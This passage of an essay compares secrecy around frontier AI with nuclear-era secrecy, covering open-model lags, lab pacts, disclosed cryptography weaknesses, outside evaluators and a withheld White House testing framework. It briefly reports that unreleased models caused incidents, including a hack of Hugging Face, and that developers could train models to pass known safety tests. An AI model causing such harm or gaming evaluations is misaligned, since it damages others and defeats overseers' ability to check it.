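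Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap for hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

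All these gaps are much shorter than the two or three years by which Union Carbide expected centrifuge secrecy to delay countries with some industry. They are also much shorter than the lead Aschenbrenner expected. He thought American laboratories could be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and that this could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. At the rate of progress he assumed, a tenfold advantage would require a two-year lead in methods, and a three-month lead would be worth only about a third more computing power.

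He could reply that the secrets leaked, as he had predicted they would within two years. The figures are consistent with this, but developers of open models could also have rediscovered the methods, read about them in papers, hired people who knew them or trained their models on closed models' answers. Better security would have prevented any thefts but not the rediscoveries, and nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributed.

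Raschka compares only models the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models internal, their real lead could be considerably longer than any of these figures. The figures also measure a lead over open models, which is different from a lead over a rival's secret models.

### Who could hold rivals to a pact?

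In 1939 a single laboratory in Paris defeated Szilard's pact to withhold fission research by publishing its results. AI companies compete for money as well as credit, so each has a stronger reason to doubt that the others would keep such a pact. They also publish on their own websites, so journal editors can't hold back their papers the way American editors did for Breit's committee in 1940.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). All six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover Moonshot or any other Chinese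 developer.

Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on how well their models predict text. A laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This pact would restrict what laboratories build, and it could work even if their methods stayed secret. But each laboratory would still have to trust the others' measurements.

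The centrifuge agreement of 1960 is a more hopeful precedent than Szilard's effort to withhold fission research, because governments could make it without asking every scientist. For AI, the American and Chinese governments would probably both have to take part. China's draft export controls would give its government some power over its own companies. However, they would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website or an app, and they would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry seems to want to control some transfers of technology without stopping Chinese companies from publishing models.

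### What silence gives away

Flerov inferred a secret project from missing physics papers. Missing AI papers reveal much less, because companies already keep most of their methods secret for commercial reasons. The companies also advertise what their models can do. Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and published the proof, so anyone who read the news learned that it had a very powerful private model.

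An AI company could hide a great deal of its progress by saying nothing about it. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test by collecting radioactive particles from the air. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that similar evidence is unlikely to reveal the first AI that surpasses people in every field. Governments may not agree, even afterwards, that an AI has reached that level.

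Partial disclosure can also go badly, as the cryptography findings showed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week. Rumours had already spread that AI was close to breaking encryption when, on Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Independent experts called the attack impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, citing private warnings from AI companies. The same day, the agency and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and cybersecurity shares rose sharply.

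The joint statement on Saturday was meant to calm people, but it also confirmed that the weaknesses existed. It said they were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US government's standards for quantum-resistant encryption. This gave foreign cryptographers a good idea of where to look, much as the Smyth Report had shown other countries which routes had worked. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because people will not replace their encryption without being told why.

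Unlike most nuclear secrets, this one does not have to last indefinitely. Once people move to the new standards, the old weaknesses will matter much less, although anyone who has saved old encrypted messages may still be able to read them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. A delay of a few months would do little against a country building a bomb, but it could be very valuable here.

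### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy about AI makes it harder for outside researchers to find faults, because they can't examine the weights of a closed model or test a model that only a company's staff can use. Unlike a bomb design locked in a safe, a model can do damage while a company is using it in secret. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

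Wellerstein observed that it is hard to argue that releasing any one small nuclear fact would improve democracy, and that the harm comes from the accumulation of secrets. The redactions in the METR assessment raise the same problem. Each may have protected a real commercial secret, but together they left readers with conclusions they could not check. METR did at least see the evidence and had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted it, whereas the experts who reviewed Chernobyl in 1986 had to rely on what Soviet officials told them.

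Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. If they can report without the company's approval, they could have the knowledge of a critic with security clearance and the independence of an outsider. Hanford's safety staff had such knowledge but could not warn the public.

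Secrecy can also cut critics off from one another inside an organization. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* argues that American plans for nuclear war were poor partly because few people could criticize them. Under Truman, top officials outside the AEC did not know how large the stockpile was becoming. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, could dismiss outside analysts because it did not share its intelligence with them. The essay recommends clear limits on what is secret and vigorous argument among the people allowed to know it. A company that uses a model only internally especially needs that argument, since its staff may be the only people who can object to how it uses the model.

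The US government has been secretive about how it oversees AI. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

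At the end of October the administration declined to produce the key documents on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) adds that officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework. Protect Democracy had also asked which "trusted partners" take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

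Officials may have good reason to hide the tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them. A statement of the framework's legal basis seems much harder for a foreign government to misuse. The panel that studied the Green Run made a similar distinction between hiding a purpose and hiding a risk. One exemption that officials cited covers classified information. Another mainly protects internal advice and drafts, so it seems a poor fit for a finished framework. A judge could order the government to release the documents, but American judges have rarely overruled the government on what should be classified.
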